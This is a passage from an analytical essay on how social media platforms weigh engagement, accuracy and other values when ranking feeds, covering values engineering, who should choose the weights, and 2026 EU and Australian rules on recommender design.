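A platform can instead set a minimum for the feed as a whole. Suppose it fills a feed with posts like A and posts like B, and maximizes engagement while requiring an average accuracy of at least 0.8. A quarter of the posts can then be like A, since 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.8. Raising the minimum to 0.81 would mean replacing another 2.5% of the feed with posts like B, which lowers average engagement by 0.01, so the platform would give up as much engagement as it gained in accuracy. A weighted sum that gave engagement and accuracy equal weight, and ignored the other two scores, would trade one for the other at the same rate.

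So a team that sets a minimum has also set a rate for trading engagement against accuracy, even if nobody writes it down. The two methods can give different results when circumstances change. Suppose rumours become more engaging and A's engagement score rises from 0.9 to 1. Under the equally weighted sum, A now always ranks above B, and if there are enough rumours, the average accuracy of the feed falls to 0.5. Under the feed-wide minimum, three-quarters of the posts are still like B.

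Minimums therefore seem better suited to harms where people agree on a limit, and weights to things like worth, where more is nearly always better. A platform can use both, but neither protects a value that has no score. The system will reduce that value whenever doing so raises the total.

### Values engineering

Platforms rarely begin by listing their values and choosing weights for all of them. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, examined how several companies had changed their recommenders and found a common practice, which they call values engineering. It has three steps:

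1. Designers notice a problem and name it, such as clickbait.
2. They turn the name into something a computer can detect, usually by training a model on examples that people have labelled.
3. They adjust the recommender so that users see less of it, or more if the thing is desirable.

Engineers can make the adjustment at different stages. They can train a model to predict the new score alongside its other targets, prefer product changes that improve it, or move and remove individual posts just before the feed appears.

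To identify clickbait, engineers at Yahoo and Facebook first tried simple measures, such as how long people stayed on a page before coming back. Models trained on human labels worked better, which the paper attributes to more human feedback and a more flexible model. The same approach can serve more ambitious aims. Twitter worked on measures of healthy conversation, which in one version included shared attention, shared reality, variety and receptivity. Spotify called a playlist "fair" if it included artists at different levels of popularity. Engineers can easily check this definition, but few musicians would consider it complete.

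Values engineering has improved real products, and it doesn't require anyone to settle what a good feed is. Its main weakness is that teams typically fix a problem after it has become widespread, and developing the research, labels and model for a fix takes months or years. A fix may also cause a new problem. For example, replacing clicks with time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure than clickbait.

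The method also depends on who notices the problem. Stray and colleagues point out that it favours issues that affect designers and their friends, as well as the designers' own moral views. Labels can reproduce such blind spots. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite reports from members of minority groups that their posts about racism were taken for hate speech because the posts repeated abuse they had received.

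### Two objectives at Facebook

In 2021, Stray and colleagues described Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" objective as an explicit proxy for wellbeing. A computer can count interactions, but whether one is meaningful depends on the people involved. Two old friends catching up and two strangers insulting each other may both produce ten comments. The company's 2018 survey found no difference in wellbeing after the change, so it does not support using these interactions as a proxy for wellbeing.

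In 2021, Facebook stopped promoting political posts based on predictions that someone would comment on or share them, according to an internal statement published by the *Wall Street Journal*. Until then, it had apparently used a single weight on comments for both birthday greetings and arguments about elections. Comments and shares are social interactions, but the change suggests that Facebook no longer trusted them as a sign of value when the subject was politics. Two other platforms told the workshop that they also used modified ranking for political and health content.

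In another attempt, users judged whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", so that they would consider people besides themselves. In the 2020 analysis of their answers, posts with very high reach were rated worse than average.

This evidence against ranking by engagement may be weaker than it looks, because a post that spreads widely reaches many people outside its intended audience, and they may judge it more harshly than the author's followers would. The analysis doesn't show how much of the difference the ranking caused.

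Using such answers in a ranking formula would raise all the problems in the example of A and B. The question leaves each person to define "good", so an answer may reflect accuracy, kindness or party loyalty. An average can also hide disagreement, because a post that half the audience calls good and half calls bad could get the same average as one that everybody finds harmless. And because the posts in question have the greatest reach, demoting them could easily reduce activity on the platform. If a new model made the feed 5% better for the world in users' own judgment and reduced visits by 1% (both figures are invented), someone at the company would still have to decide whether to ship it, ship a weaker version, or drop it.

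### Who should choose the weights

At present the company usually chooses. It has the data and the engineers, and it can correct a mistake within days. But it also profits from engagement, and people who don't use the platform have no say in a decision that may affect them.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue for giving users more control over what they see. People want different things for good reasons. Some would rather never see unreliable content, while others want to know which false stories their relatives are reading so they can talk to them about it. A single central rule can't suit both groups. Bluesky already lets users subscribe to different feed algorithms, and Mastodon lets users join servers with different policies.

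User choice works best for values that concern mainly the user, such as worth, and less well when one person's choice affects others. Suppose everyone on a platform would like a calmer public debate, but each person also enjoys posts that mock the other side. If they all set their own bridging weight to zero, they get the feeds they asked for but a public debate that nobody wanted. The students who used an app they wished didn't exist were in a similar position. In practice, few people use controls, and people who adjust several values at once find it harder to recognise the resulting feed as their own.

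A representative panel could consider the effects on everyone. Stray and colleagues' 2021 paper describes a small precedent at a volunteer food delivery service. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences about how to match donations with recipients. The system then combined the models' rankings using the Borda voting rule, which gives each option points according to its place in each ranking. The designers reported that the system distributed food better and that people thought it was fairer.

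The voting rule can determine the result. In a hypothetical example, a panel of 100 people ranks three weightings for a feed.

| Panel members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Mostly engagement | Balanced | Mostly accuracy |
| 40 | Mostly accuracy | Balanced | Mostly engagement |
| 15 | Balanced | Mostly accuracy | Mostly engagement |

If only first choices count, "mostly engagement" wins with 45 votes. Under the Borda rule, a first choice earns 2 points and a second choice earns 1. "Balanced" then wins with 115 points, ahead of "mostly accuracy" with 95 and "mostly engagement" with 90. Somebody has to choose the voting rule and the panel's members before the panel meets. A platform with users in a hundred countries can't list the people it affects as easily as a food charity can. A panel that meets twice a year also couldn't review every change to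 the formula.

Legislators have an authority that companies and panels lack. A law also binds all platforms at once, whereas a company that sacrifices engagement on its own may lose users to a rival that doesn't. But governments have a strong interest in what people read about them. A ruling party that could set the accuracy weight, or appoint the people who label posts as accurate, could use that power against its critics. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise that a government could use their own method to force values on a population.

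None of the four seems right for every value. A more sensible division would have users control the weight on worth, the law set minimum protections against severe harms, and a panel review how the platform handles accuracy and bridging. The company would still have to combine their decisions into one formula, but it could publish the formula and give reasons for it.

### Neutrality, paternalism and changed minds

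Ranking only by engagement is as much a choice as any other weighting. In the example of A and B, it means setting w to 100% and the other weights to zero. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that the resulting feed is "far from value-neutral", because engagement favours content that excites or provokes. Both points count against the common objection that ranking by engagement is neutral because the platform gives people what they respond to and doesn't judge which posts are good.

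The objection is partly right. A platform has to decide whether a claim about vaccines is true if it ranks by accuracy, but not if it ranks by clicks. People who distrust the company may reasonably prefer that it make fewer such judgements. But this limit on the company's power over opinion has to be weighed against what engagement-based ranking does to users. Stray and colleagues add in their 2022 synthesis that a system can't simply avoid what is bad. Someone who objects to optimising engagement still has to say what the feed should optimise instead.

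The charge of paternalism, that a platform shouldn't decide what is good for adults, doesn't apply to many proposed changes. Demoting a false rumour because it may harm other people may be wrong for other reasons, but it isn't paternalistic. Following what people ask for when it conflicts with what they click on isn't paternalistic either. If someone presses "not interested" on diet videos and the system keeps showing them because she watches a few seconds of each, the existing feed is overriding her decision.

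The charge is strongest when a person asks for something likely to hurt them. Stray and colleagues imagine that a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and that research indicates diet videos lead to bad outcomes for such people. They ask whether the platform may, or even must, withhold the videos when the user has explicitly asked to see them. Inferring the disorder is itself an intrusion, since the user may not have told anyone about it.

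One reply is that the platform has no neutral option here either, because it has to choose which of thousands of videos to recommend. It can stop recommending diet videos but still let the user search for them, which restricts her much less than removing them would. This seems a reasonable compromise for adults, though it depends on correctly inferring who has an eating disorder. If 1% of users have one, and a detector flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else (invented figures), only about 15% of the people it flags will have an eating disorder.

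Another difficulty is that the feed may change what a person wants. Suppose a man joins a platform to watch cycling videos, and a year later he watches mostly politics and says he is glad. Judging the feed by his original preferences would count any new interest as damage, while judging it by his new ones could credit the platform for satisfying tastes it created.

Stray and colleagues' 2021 paper suggests asking users for an informed judgement in retrospect. The platform could show the man a summary of what it had recommended over the past month and how he had used it, give him time to think, and ask how well this matched his goals. The technology industry calls one version of this the "regret test". The method relies on his later judgement, so it can't detect when he approves only because the feed has changed him. A platform could partly correct for this by also asking users what they want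 when they join and keeping their answers. If the man's earlier and later judgements both favour a new ranking, the platform can be fairly confident that it is better for him. If they conflict, higher satisfaction at the end of the year is weak evidence that the ranking is an improvement.

### What the law now requires

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves most of these choices to platforms. But Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The European Commission applied both duties to recommender design several times in 2026.

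In February 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalised recommendations. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. An engagement objective would count a teenager opening the app at two in the morning as a success, while the Commission treats such use as a warning sign.

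Similar findings against Facebook and Instagram followed in July. In early September, a Commission spokesperson said it had not been offered anything satisfactory enough to close the case (Eunews, 2026). In August, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims brought by US states. The deal also restricts how long young people can scroll, according to Bloomberg's *Australia targets social media algorithms in its crackdown on Big Tech* (2026).

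The European Commission's finding of 6 November, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, comes closest to addressing the ranking formula. It objects to "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks TikTok's "not interested" button may do too little because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' express choices. The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly.

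This dispute is about weights, because if TikTok stopped using viewing time, somebody would still have to decide how much each remaining signal, such as likes, should count in the ranking. All these findings are preliminary, so TikTok and Meta can still contest them. A final decision against TikTok could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its provider's worldwide annual turnover.

The Act also requires platforms to let users switch off profiling (personalisation based on data about them). The Straits Times' *Australia targets social-media algorithms with new user-choice rules* reports that after the rule took effect, regulators complained that platforms hadn't made opting out simple enough.

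Australia has tried to solve that problem with a rule in its Digital Duty of Care bill, which parliament passed on 25 November 2026. The rule, called "My Feed, My Way", requires platforms to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed shows personalised recommendations or only posts from friends and accounts they follow, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026). Khaama Press' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants* reports that the choice is for people over 16 and that the law takes effect 12 months after its passage.

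Users can choose a personalised default, so some early coverage, including Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026), overstated this change by describing it as a switch to chronological defaults. A feed of followed accounts also needn't be chronological, since a platform could put those accounts' most engaging posts first unless the detailed rules forbid it.

The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* found that most experts would have preferred that people get personalised recommendations only if they ask for them. Rashina Hoda, a professor of software engineering at Monash University, worried that social media encourages inertia that would limit how many people opt out. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that if people want to "doomscroll", "that's up to them", a direct answer to the charge of paternalism.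 Hutchinson reports the platforms' objection that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but then engage with it less, and he asks whether less engagement would be such a bad thing.

The Australian law also imposes a broader duty to take reasonable steps against serious harm. Goel (2026), in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*, says platforms must submit risk assessments at least once a year and notify regulators before making significant changes that could create new risks. Critics object mainly to the breadth of the duty. The American ambassador, David Brat, warned that vague definitions of harm and fines of up to 5% of global turnover could lead platforms to restrict lawful content.

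| Rule | What it mainly protects | Effect on the ranking objective |
|---|---|---|
| EU duty to assess and reduce risks | Wellbeing, in the TikTok and Meta cases | Limits the harm an objective may cause, but leaves its choice to the platform |
| EU proposal to stop TikTok using viewing time | Wellbeing and user control | Removes one signal and asks for more weight on explicit preferences, without saying how much |
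| EU option to switch off profiling | User control | Removes personalisation for those who choose it |
| Australian choice of default feed | User control | Removes recommended posts for those who choose it |
| Australian duty of care | Safety, especially of people under 18 | Sets limits, but specifies no objective |
| Meta's settlement with US states | Young people's wellbeing | Limits how long they can scroll, but doesn't choose what they see |

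These rules mostly remove or restrict an objective, and none provides a complete replacement. Governments have good reason not to provide one, since an official formula for accuracy or democratic health would be open to abuse. But removing an objective can harm values the rule doesn't mention. Chronological feeds tested in 2020, for example, increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Australians who choose to see only the accounts they follow may see less of this content, because they will no longer be recommended posts from strangers, but that depends on whom they follow.
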